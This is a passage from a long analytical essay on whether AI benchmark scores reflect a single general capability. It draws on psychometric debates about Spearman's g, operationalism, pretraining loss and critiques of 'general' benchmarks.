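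Epoch AI also warns that some pairs of benchmarks had only about five models in common, and that the time span of the models affects the correlations. METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for rankings to differ. Correlations can therefore be high across six years of models but much lower among the models that a buyer or regulator is choosing between today.

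*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models and kept only one factor after a comparison with random data. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. The paper treats this as strong evidence for a general capability, but also as a sign of redundancy, since many popular benchmarks appear to measure the same thing. Any redundancy limits the evidence for a general capability, because benchmarks that resemble one another are less informative about generality than the same number of varied ones.

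### The indifference of the indicator

If a general factor is real, it should not matter much which tests an evaluator uses to find it. Spearman called this the indifference of the indicator. A vocabulary test and a test of visual patterns differ in content, but each should indicate the same *g*. Two large collections of different tests should therefore rank people nearly the same way.

In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues checked this prediction with 436 adults who had taken three batteries of tests, designed by different psychologists with different ideas about which abilities mattered. They extracted a general factor from each battery, and the correlations between the three factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A later study of 500 Dutch seamen used five batteries and found correlations of at least 0.95, with one exception. A short battery made up of four similar kinds of puzzle had correlations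 with the others as low as 0.77. The choice of battery makes little difference to the general factor only when each battery is varied enough for the peculiarities of its tests to cancel out.

Three different selections of tests gave the same ordering of people, which is the best reply to the suspicion that a general factor is an accident of test selection. The result is weaker evidence against the view that all mental tests draw on the same stock of small abilities, because two large and varied samples from that stock would also give the same ordering.

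There is less evidence of this kind for machines. In the same research as the 156-model analysis, ten models took adapted versions of three tests that neuropsychologists use with patients, in which the test-taker completes visual patterns, searches boxes for hidden tokens, or sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. Although these tasks look nothing like questions about science or code, the models' overall scores on them correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks, as the indifference of the indicator would predict. For the picture version of the pattern test, however, the correlation was only 0.09. Ten models are too few to tell whether that version measures something separate or the low figure is partly chance.

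### Pretraining loss as a candidate cause

Psychologists have never agreed on a physical quantity that could be *g*. Researchers who study machines have a candidate, which developers measure without using any benchmark questions. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss is its average error on text it has not seen:

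loss = −(1/n) · Σ ln p_i

Here p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and *n* is the number of tokens. If the model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, their losses are 0.69 and 1.39, and the average is 1.04. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call the average loss log-perplexity.

Loss, the error in a model's predictions of text, falls fairly regularly as developers use more computing power, more data and larger models. Lower loss is a plausible common cause of higher scores across the benchmarks because the training text covers so many subjects. To predict the next line of a proof, a program or a medical case, a model has to learn regularities in each field, and one training process improves all these predictions together.

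In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the benchmark scores of roughly 100 public models and found that the first principal component accounted for about 80 percent of the variance. Within a family of similar models, this component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computing power into capability. The researchers called these relationships observational scaling laws because they came from existing models rather than newly trained ones.

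In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, made the case for loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a better predictor. OpenAI published its own loss measurements with the article. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists them as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that loss measures prediction and not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks the performance people notice in practice.

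*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, measured on text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This sudden change is a useful test of the idea that loss drives general capability. If the idea is right, capability indices should have sped up at about the same time.

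According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers reported in December 2026 that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index has a matching break in its trend. The researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a longer output, for example to reason before answering, and that this ability can raise benchmark scores when loss hardly changes.

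The opposite mismatch had occurred earlier. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Kaplan (2026), in Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but is unaffected by this later stage. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) makes a similar point about OpenAI's whole record: loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

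Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the relative importance of loss using 19 open-weights reasoning models. Loss and release date together accounted for 90 percent of the variance in their ECI scores. Among models with the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as those of the best open models. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead of code, so it probably does not depend on the choice of text. It is uncertain whether the result also holds for the leading closed models.

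Low pretraining loss is therefore a good candidate for an important cause of high scores across many benchmarks, but it cannot be the only cause. This is compatible with a general capability, because a single property can have several causes. Diet and exercise both affect physical fitness, for example, and fitness is still a single property if both change the same thing.

### From a common ranking to a common cause

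Critics can accept that benchmarks rank models in much the same order and still deny that the models share one general ability. Large cities have more dentists, restaurants and bus routes than small ones, so all three counts rank cities in much the same order. The common cause is population, not a "general amenity" that produces all three. Similarly, newer and larger models may do better on everything because their developers spent more on each of many separate skills. Thomson's overlapping abilities could also explain the similar rankings.

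Defenders reply partly with experiments. Google researchers trained PaLM 2 at four sizes, from about 4 billion to 16 billion parameters, and tested the models on 27 benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac report that performance improved with size, though not in a straight line on every test. Because the researchers deliberately changed one general input and scores rose on many different tasks, this is better evidence of a common cause than correlations among unrelated models.

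It does not fully answer the critics, because population is a common cause too. A larger model might have room for more separate skills. Defenders can respond that their claim never required a single mechanism. Ilić and Gignac suggest that models may share "a common underlying efficiency in processing information and solving problems", and Spearman allowed that his fundamental function might be a group of functions. On this view, a general capability is whatever property of a model makes its scores rise together, even if that property has many parts.

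Evaluators can test that weaker claim. If training increases one general capability, scores should improve on every benchmark that measures it, including those the developers did not have in mind. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on several measures around the time that reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. An index based on the second version of WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, showed no such acceleration. Models tested on WeirdML get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions like these. If so, some of the gain elsewhere was specific to the kinds of tasks developers trained for. A defender of the claim could answer that WeirdML's tight limits hide a general improvement. That answer would be more convincing if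 scores rose when the limits were relaxed.

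## The operationalist view that a score means only performance on the test

If models improve on most benchmarks but not on WeirdML, people who believe in a general capability have to say whether it rose. An operationalist would say only that the models got better at some tests and not at another, because on this view there is no further quantity behind the scores.

### Bridgman's analysis of length

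The doctrine comes from physics. Percy Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), every existing gauge broke down at such pressures, so he had to find new ways to measure them and decide what a reading meant when no older instrument could check it. Einstein's theory of relativity also made him cautious. Physicists had assumed that "at the same time" meant the same for distant events as for nearby ones, without specifying how to tell whether distant events were simultaneous.

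Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, concluded that "the concept is synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". His main example was length. A builder measures a house by laying a rod along it repeatedly and counting. A surveyor measures a large piece of land by sighting on distant points and calculating from the angles, which assumes that light travels in straight lines. An astronomer measuring the distance to a star depends entirely on light and on further assumptions. To Bridgman these were different concepts, and strictly each needed its own name. He accepted a shared name for convenience, as long as the procedures gave the same results wherever people could use both, but warned that more accurate instruments might one day reveal a difference.

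He also held that a concept has no meaning outside the range in which someone can carry out the operations that define it. People will make statements beyond that range anyway, and he asked only that they recognize those statements as extrapolations.

The operations behind a benchmark score include the questions, the scoring rule, the tools a model may use and how much effort it may spend. On version 5 of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. In Bridgman's terms, the two scores measure different things because the operations differ.

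### Boring's defence of intelligence tests

The psychologist Edwin Boring applied a similar idea to intelligence four years before Bridgman's book. American army psychologists had tested recruits during the First World War, and the results started a public argument. Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned that people could easily mistake an intelligence test for a measure like a ruler because its results were numbers. Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), proposed a deliberately narrow definition: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He regretted that psychologists had not chosen a more technical word, since the ordinary meaning of intelligence is much broader.

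Boring called this sentence a point of departure, which psychologists should keep until observation allowed them to extend it, though people often quote it as if he thought there was nothing more to find out. He extended it by using correlation. If another capacity correlated with the intelligence test at 60 percent, he took it to be about 60 percent intelligence and 40 percent special ability. (Statisticians now square the correlation, which gives 36 percent.) Separate tests in a battery correlated less highly with each other than whole batteries did, and Boring inferred that each test involved a common factor and a special ability. He compared the common factor to power and each special ability to a machine that uses it.

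Boring thought the tests were useful because people's scores were stable and children mostly kept their rank as they grew up. He objected to treating the score as a measure of the whole mind. Some competent army surgeons, for example, had scored low, but no one questioned their value to the army. The public was alarmed when psychologists reported that the average American had a "mental age" of fourteen, but the figure meant only that performance on these tests stopped improving at about that age. People's knowledge and skill continued to grow after that.

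An operationalist can report more than a list of separate scores, because calculating a correlation is also an operation. They can accept all 66 positive correlations that Ilić and Gignac found among twelve tests, and can report that models with high scores on one test usually had high scores on the others. But they can't treat an unseen common cause as already established. A forecast for a thirteenth test extrapolates from the first twelve, and only running the test can justify it.

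### Three uses of the doctrine

For AI, people can use operationalism to define general capability, to limit what evaluators report, or to criticize broad conclusions.

The operationalist view defines general capability as whatever a chosen index measures. If the index is version 5 of the Intelligence Index, then Claude Opus 5.5 was the most capable model at its launch in October 2026 because it had the highest score. But this gives no reason to expect Opus 5.5 to do well at anything outside the index's nine evaluations. Predicting that would require evidence that the index is related to something else. *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014), a modern defence of Boring's phrase, accepts this consequence. It argues that if *g* is only an index and causes nothing, a total test score is just a weighted sum, and the choice between indices is a practical matter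 that depends mainly on how well each predicts.

Such a definition can still be useful in law, where officials need a threshold they can check. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect benchmarks to be fundamental to how the European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models as posing systemic risks. A regulator could stipulate that any model above a certain score has "high-impact capabilities", but that would not establish whether those models are in fact more dangerous.

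An evaluator can also use operationalism to limit claims, by reporting only the score and the test conditions. Hoscilowicz (2026) defends this practice in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, arguing that researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence and that applying the word to AI may bring in assumptions from biology. He therefore treats capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". He also limits his claims to a model's outputs, because several incompatible accounts of what happens inside the model can fit the same outputs. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) supports a similar limit, arguing that scores alone measure at best how a model performs on a particular dataset and learning problem.

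Reporting a score only as performance on the test makes reports more accurate, but it leaves readers to work out what the score implies about other tasks. A company told that a model scored 46 percent on FrontierCode 2.0 at maximum effort still has to guess how the model would do on the company's own code, and it probably knows less about the benchmark than the evaluator does. For this reason, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* defends going beyond the score and using capability tests to learn about a wide range of tasks when nobody can test them all, provided that researchers state and check the assumptions involved.

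Operationalism is useful for criticizing arguments that define a capability narrowly and then conclude something broad. In 2024 *Nature* ran a headline announcing that AI now beat humans at basic tasks, based on AI systems having matched or passed people on benchmarks with labels such as "Reading Comprehension". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* that surpassing people on a benchmark named after a general ability is different from surpassing them at the ability. The argument behind the headline used "reading comprehension" first for a score on certain passages and questions, and then for what people ordinarily mean by the phrase. Mitchell calls such a name a "wishful mnemonic", because it describes what a dataset's makers hope it tests. AI models have become far stronger since then, but that doesn't make a benchmark's name any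 better as evidence of what they can do.

### Raji and colleagues on "general" benchmarks

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) develop this criticism at length in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything. It has a room for carrots, a hall for tall things, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues compare the idea of such a museum to the idea that a benchmark can measure general ability. They examine ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a suite of language tasks.

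They object first to how the makers chose the benchmarks' contents. A real test of general language understanding would need tasks based on a theory of what understanding involves. GLUE's creators informally surveyed colleagues, collected 30 proposals and filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licences and file formats. The final tasks were all in English. Four concerned inference, two concerned similarity and paraphrase, and two used single sentences. ImageNet's creators took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for a different purpose. About 45 percent of ImageNet's images came from the United States and only about 1 percent each from China and India.

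Raji and colleagues also argue that a larger dataset would not solve the problem. Every dataset is finite and comes from particular people, places and times, whereas knowledge of the world is open-ended.

The finite size of a benchmark is not a decisive objection by itself, though. Pollsters can estimate a whole country's opinions from a thousand people because they know who the voters are and can select some at random. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends benchmarks in a similar way, arguing that nobody can test a system on every possible input, so evaluators use a sufficiently representative set of examples. But it is hard to say what the examples should represent. There is no list of all intellectual tasks to sample from at random, and GLUE's creators used whatever colleagues suggested and licences allowed. The way examples are selected is therefore a stronger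 objection than their limited number. Image classifiers, for instance, are much more likely to recognize cows on grass than on a beach. A test set of ten million pictures of cows in fields would miss this weakness, while a small set with varied backgrounds could reveal it.

Raji and colleagues think the word "general" misleads researchers into treating a benchmark as a goal for the whole field and paying less attention to what it leaves out. Its creators may also feel less need to describe its limits. Companies then quote the results in advertising. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Few readers would have drawn that conclusion from a list of SuperGLUE's tasks, which were four question-answering tasks, two inference tasks, one on the meanings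 of ambiguous words and one on which expressions refer to the same thing.

They still want benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, but for broader questions they want other methods, such as analysing a system's errors, auditing it for harm to particular groups, or removing one component at a time to see what each contributes.

Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, believe that even a suite of benchmarks cannot characterize broader capabilities. They point out that a scholar and an answer key would both get 100 percent on an exam, although the answer key has none of the scholar's intelligence. This is a good argument against relying on one exam, but a weaker one against a varied suite, because an answer key to one exam is useless for the next, whereas models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

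Their practical example is harder to dismiss. A Canadian court held Air Canada liable after its customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a discount that did not exist. Saxon and colleagues presume that the chatbot used a GPT model, and note that GPT-3.5 had nearly the best results on a large suite of general benchmarks. An average score over such a suite gives little warning of this mistake. A test built from the airline's own rules might have revealed it, and building that test would not have required a theory of general capability.

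### When developers train for the benchmark

Raji and colleagues worried that a benchmark could draw a field's attention to the wrong goal. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that it can also change what people think the goal is. Every benchmark rests on assumptions about what counts as having a capability. Once researchers accept a high score as evidence of the capability, developers improve their systems by that standard. Over time, researchers come to understand the capability as whatever the benchmark can detect.

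This differs from contamination and goes beyond Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Goodhart's law assumes that the real goal stays the same while the measure stops tracking it. In Kalaitzidis's account, the goal changes too, so nobody notices a gap between the two.

Kalaitzidis illustrates this with a 2026 proposal for AI that would learn independently from experience. The proposal criticizes current models for learning almost nothing once in use. But Kalaitzidis objects that its method of evaluating the new systems still rewards reaching a fixed standard on predefined tasks. If evaluators count only how many attempts a system needs, they can't tell whether it corrects itself through feedback from its surroundings or reaches the standard by some other route.

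One worked example shows that the problem can occur but doesn't establish that it is common. Developers have been training for benchmarks for decades, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reasonably argues that if progress in AI is real, benchmarks must in some sense have worked. Evaluators also sometimes notice what a benchmark leaves out. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's change, a broader standard than whether the code runs correctly. Kalaitzidis says that researchers should reject his framework if standard benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as tests built by his method.

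An operationalist who defines a capability as whatever the benchmark measures cannot make Kalaitzidis's criticism, because under that definition the capability cannot lose anything when developers train for the benchmark. To describe the loss, he needs an idea of the capability that is independent of the test.

### The gap between open-weight and closed models

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index with version 5, and the reported gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The company had removed three evaluations, added two, revised three others and changed the weights. In version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46.

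Four evaluations, all of them new or revised, account for nearly the whole gap. Each contribution below is the difference between the two models' scores multiplied by the evaluation's weight:

| Evaluation | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 15% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 10% | 3.1 points |
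| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 28% at most | 15% | at least 2.7 points |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 61% | 45% | 10% | 1.6 points |

These add up to at least 11 points. The other five evaluations, which have half the weight, nearly cancel out. On one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model.

Part of the change may come from a wider spread of scores overall. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at low and maximum effort was 20 points in version 4.3 and 29 in version 5, and the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol grew from 10 points to 20. If all gaps had grown in these proportions, a 3-point gap would have become 4 to 6 points. The rest of the increase probably comes from the content of the new tests.

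The result also depends on what counts as open. The developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro had not yet released the model's weights. Among models that people could already download, the highest score was 32, which makes the gap 26 points.

An operationalist would deny that any of these gaps is the real one. Each is the correct result of a different procedure, and Bridgman would have wanted a different name for each. People who believe in a single general capability expect one true gap and would treat 3 and 12 as imperfect estimates of it. They might check whether public questions in the older version favoured open-weight models, and they would prefer a scale built to measure one underlying capability, such as the ECI. If the general factor is only a summary, the gap depends on which abilities a suite samples, and version 5 includes more tests on which closed models lead. Someone who thinks of capability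 as a profile would report nine separate gaps and no total.

The operationalist answer suits a weighted average like the Intelligence Index but is less helpful to a government deciding how closely to watch open-weight models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* recommends asking which property of a benchmark result survives: the ordering, the level or the construct. Here the ordering survives, because the best open-weight model is behind in both versions. That may be enough for a buyer choosing which model to try first. A government that needs to know how far behind open-weight models are cannot rely on either figure without evidence about the tasks that concern it.

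### Whether a test can be wrong

If a concept means nothing more than the procedure for measuring it, the procedure cannot measure it badly. Yet evaluators regularly find and correct faults in benchmarks. For version 5, Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous and erroneous questions in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and removed others that had become too easy or were public. Models' scores fell by 2 points on average. The company called the result a cleaned version of its benchmark, but a strict operationalist would have to say that the revised test defines a new concept and is neither more nor less accurate than the old one.

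Operationalists can partly answer this objection. The test's rule is to give credit for true answers, so a wrong answer key breaks the rule, and checking whether an answer is true is an operation like any other. But a test can be scored according to its rules and still mislead. Mitchell describes a system that classified skin cancers from photographs and used the presence of a ruler as an important cue, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. The answer key and the scores could both be correct. The mistake was to conclude that the system could recognize cancer, and identifying that mistake requires a concept of recognizing cancer that goes beyond the score.

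The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a different objection, that Bridgman's rule would produce endless concepts of length and temperature and prevent scientists from forming simple general laws. Under the same rule, every new prompt, tool or effort setting used to test an AI model would define another capability. Nobody could say that models have become better at mathematics since 2023, because the tests have changed.

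Bridgman later moderated his position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he admitted in 1938 that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context", and in 1953 he complained that operationalism had become a Frankenstein that had got away from him. He allowed physicists to discuss the stress inside a solid body, which no instrument measures directly, provided that the theory as a whole connected with measurement somewhere. The capability value in the ECI formula would meet this weaker requirement, since Epoch AI calculates it from benchmark scores and it implies expected scores on other benchmarks. Bridgman's later position therefore allows claims about a general capability, provided that they have consequences somebody could measure.

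In the 1950s, psychologists adopted multiple or convergent operationism, in which a definition is a provisional tool and one concept can have several measuring procedures. A test can then be wrong, because other procedures can contradict it. The potter Josiah Wedgwood gave an early example in the eighteenth century. Mercury thermometers failed in the heat of his kilns, so he measured temperature by how much pieces of clay shrank. He later converted his scale to Fahrenheit using the expansion of silver, whose range overlapped the top of the mercury scale and the bottom of the clay scale. Epoch AI uses much the same logic when it links models tested on only one benchmark through a model tested on two.

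Wedgwood's conversion gave 21,877°F for his air furnace. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that the scale put the melting point of silver at four and a half times the temperature of red heat, although every practical chemist knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red. Ordinary experience of fuel, furnaces and melting metal was enough to show that Wedgwood's numbers were wrong, even without a rival thermometer.

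*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) applies a similar standard to machine learning, arguing that researchers should suspect a measurement failure, not random noise, when acceptable procedures for measuring the same thing disagree systematically. By this standard, gaps of 3 and 12 points should worry anyone who reads both versions of the Intelligence Index as measures of general capability, but not someone who reads each as a summary of performance on different tasks. Evaluators need to say what two procedures are supposed to measure before they can decide whether the results should agree. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that they usually leave this unstated, although the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that testers state it and check the predictions that follow from it.

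## The view that the general factor is a summary and not a trait

Scores on many tests can rise and fall together even if no single ability causes them all to do so. People who hold this view accept the positive correlations and, unlike strict operationalists, accept that real abilities cause the scores, but they think there are many such abilities. To them, the general factor is like a student's grade average, which reflects the grades in every subject but doesn't cause any of them.

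Psychologists distinguish psychometric *g* from psychological *g*. Psychometric *g* is the general factor that an analyst calculates from a table of correlations, and hardly anyone disputes that it exists. Psychological *g* is a single property of the mind that makes people do well or badly on all the tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* applies the same distinction to language models. Three theories of human intelligence explain psychometric *g* without psychological *g*.

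### Thomson's dice

By 1912, Spearman was relying on a hierarchy he had often noticed in correlation tables, as well as on the correlations being positive. If an analyst lists the tests from most to least correlated with the rest, the correlations fall steadily from left to right and from top to bottom, and any two columns keep a roughly constant ratio. A single general factor would produce this pattern. Spearman argued that abilities shared by only some of the tests would instead produce separate clusters of high correlations.

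Thomson (1916) replied in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* that Spearman had assumed the clusters did not overlap. To avoid arguments about psychology, Thomson invented ten "tests" whose scores were totals of dice. Of his 145 dice, 109 counted towards one test each and the other 36 towards several, but never more than five. He and some students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class.

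The correlation between two such tests depends on how many dice they share:

r = shared dice / √(dice in one test × dice in the other)

One test used 20 dice, another used 21, and they had five in common, so their expected correlation was 5/√420, or 0.24. Thomson applied Spearman's own check, in which a value of 1 indicated a general factor, and the dice gave an average of 1.04. He also constructed a table that did contain a general factor, and its correlations differed from those in the dice table by only 0.016 on average. He would have needed more than a thousand test-takers to tell the two tables apart.

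Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the dice in advance. Thomson agreed that the arrangement was not random, but argued that Spearman's check could not detect it. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, and called its existence "an entirely open question" as far as the mathematics went.

### Random samples from many elements

Thomson's later theory did not need a special arrangement. According to *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025), a critical history of the dispute, Thomson proposed that the mind contains a large number *N* of independent elements, which he called bonds. They might be inherited traits, facts, skills or habits of thought. In this theory, each test draws on a random share *p* of the bonds, and a more demanding test draws on a larger share.

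Two tests with shares p₁ and p₂ use p₁N and p₂N elements, and on average p₁p₂N of these are the same. The rule for dice then gives

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

Suppose there are 1,000 elements and each of twelve tests draws on 790 of them, so *p* is 0.79. Any two tests share about 624 elements, so all 66 correlations are about 624/790, or 0.79, as in the earlier worked example. The first component again accounts for 81 percent of the variance. Yet a test-taker who is strong in one element is no more likely than anyone else to be strong in another, and only about 59 of the 1,000 elements contribute to all twelve tests.

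The formula also explains why a single ability fits these scores so well. Since √(p₁p₂) equals √p₁ × √p₂, the correlation between two tests is the product of two numbers, one for each test. The one-factor hypothesis predicts the same pattern, with √p as the loading. An analyst would find a loading of 0.89 for every test and no reason to reject the hypothesis. David Bartholomew, Ian Deary and Martin Lawn revived Thomson's theory in 2009 and concluded that "there is no statistical means of distinguishing between the two" models.

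A high total score is still informative under Thomson's theory. In the example, the total of the twelve tests correlates at 0.99 with the average strength of all 1,000 elements. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary developed a way to estimate a person's capacity from a modern version of the theory. They stress that the theory's account of the brain is radically different from Spearman's, even though the statistics are the same.

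### Objections to the sampling theory

Tredoux argues that Thomson only divided *g* into pieces, because an element that can help with any test is already a small general ability, and the share of elements a test uses is another name for its loading on *g*. This is a fair description of the example, where the average element contributes to between nine and ten of the twelve tests. But the elements are independent of one another, so strengthening one in a student or an AI model would leave the rest unchanged.

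Tredoux also thinks the theory leaves out how a mind would use its elements. A hard problem often has several steps that depend on one another, so something has to divide up the work and combine the results. An explanation of intelligence would need to include this organization, which a pool of independent elements lacks.

The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised empirical objections. Some very narrow tests load highly on *g*, although a narrow test should draw on few elements. Some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the others, whereas damage to widely shared elements should affect nearly everything. These findings count against random sampling in people, but they don't restore the argument from correlations to a single ability,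 because other theories also explain the correlations without one.

### Abilities that help each other grow

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposed an explanation called mutualism and introduced it with a comparison to lakes. Suppose lakes with better water also have more animals and a greater variety of plants. These measurements could all rise together because the parts of a lake affect each other, rather than because a single property makes a lake healthy. In the same way, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies for solving problems, and better strategies make memory more efficient.

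The model describes how each ability grows:

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_j x_i / K_i

Here x_i is the current level of ability *i*, a_i is its growth rate, and K_i is the limit it would reach alone. M_ij is how much ability *j* boosts its growth, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Without the sum, the ability would grow quickly and then level off at K_i.

Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when

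x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

Each ability therefore ends at its own limit plus a contribution from every other ability. The main simulations had 16 abilities with an average limit of 3, and each helped every other with a strength of 0.05. A typical ability satisfies x = 3 + 15 × 0.05 × x, so it reaches 12, four times what it would have reached alone.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose limits for the 16 abilities were unrelated. When the abilities did not help each other, the correlations between them were close to zero. When the abilities did help each other, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the results well. The correlations were also about 0.5 when the researchers removed the mutual help and gave people correlated limits, as a theory of general ability would suggest. In the simulation with mutual help, one person could have a high total because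 of exceptional limits for memory and another because of exceptional limits for language.

Mutualism also predicts that early test scores will correlate only weakly with later ones, because the final levels depend on the limits and not on the starting levels. A study published in 1949 followed children to the age of 18 and found almost no correlation between their test performance in their first three years and at 18. The correlation rose during childhood, as it does in the model. This supports mutualism, although tests for infants may measure different things from tests for adults.

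The model works only if the abilities help each other fairly weakly. If 16 abilities all help each other equally, they grow without limit once the strength of that help reaches 1/15, or about 0.067. Van der Maas and colleagues still found positive correlations when the strengths varied and some were negative, so the result does not require every ability to help every other.

### A shared bottleneck

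In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) returned to Thomson's idea of overlap but replaced random elements with processes that psychologists had studied. A vocabulary test uses verbal processes and a mental rotation test uses spatial ones, but both also use some of the executive processes that keep a goal in mind, direct attention and block distractions. The executive processes used vary from test to test, but they overlap much more than the verbal and spatial processes do.

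In Thomson's theory the elements add up, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Process overlap theory allows this within an area but not between areas. The chance of solving a problem is the chance of meeting its executive demands multiplied by the chance of meeting its verbal or spatial demands. Someone with a 50 percent chance of meeting the executive demands and a 90 percent chance of meeting the verbal ones has a 45 percent chance of answering correctly, and even perfect verbal skill would raise it only to 50. For someone with a 95 percent chance of meeting the executive demands, the same verbal improvement would raise that person's chance from about 86 percent to 95.

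Executive processes therefore act as a bottleneck. In a group where many people fail at this stage, differences in verbal and spatial skill have less effect on scores, so the tests correlate more strongly. Some evidence for this comes from experiments in which people watched two streams of letters and numbers and had to switch between them when a signal appeared. Almost everyone who scored well below average on a reasoning test sometimes failed to follow the signal, though they could repeat the instruction correctly afterwards. People who scored above average almost never failed to follow it.

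Kovacs and Conway argue that executive processes are several distinct processes, and not general ability under another name, as a believer in general ability might claim. For example, very simple mental tasks correlate with *g* but not with one another, as would happen if *g* combined separate sources. Their theory is still closer to Spearman's than Thomson's is, because it includes processes that are useful in almost every field. A language model could have a similar bottleneck. If it loses track of its instructions during long tasks, it may fail at both programming and office work for that reason, even though its skill in each is separate.

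Kovacs and Conway (2019) argue that verbal and spatial abilities are real causes of test scores, but that *g* is only a formative index, meaning a summary calculated from the scores. They conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities, and that explaining test scores by *g* creates "an illusion of explanation".

### Gould and Shalizi on reification

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known version of this complaint in his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*. He accused Spearman's followers of reification, treating an abstraction as a real thing that has effects. To illustrate, he listed his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies. All five rise over the years, so they correlate strongly and have a large first principal component, but nobody would look for a hidden entity that causes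 it. The example fits AI benchmarks well, since scores on nearly all of them have also risen over time.

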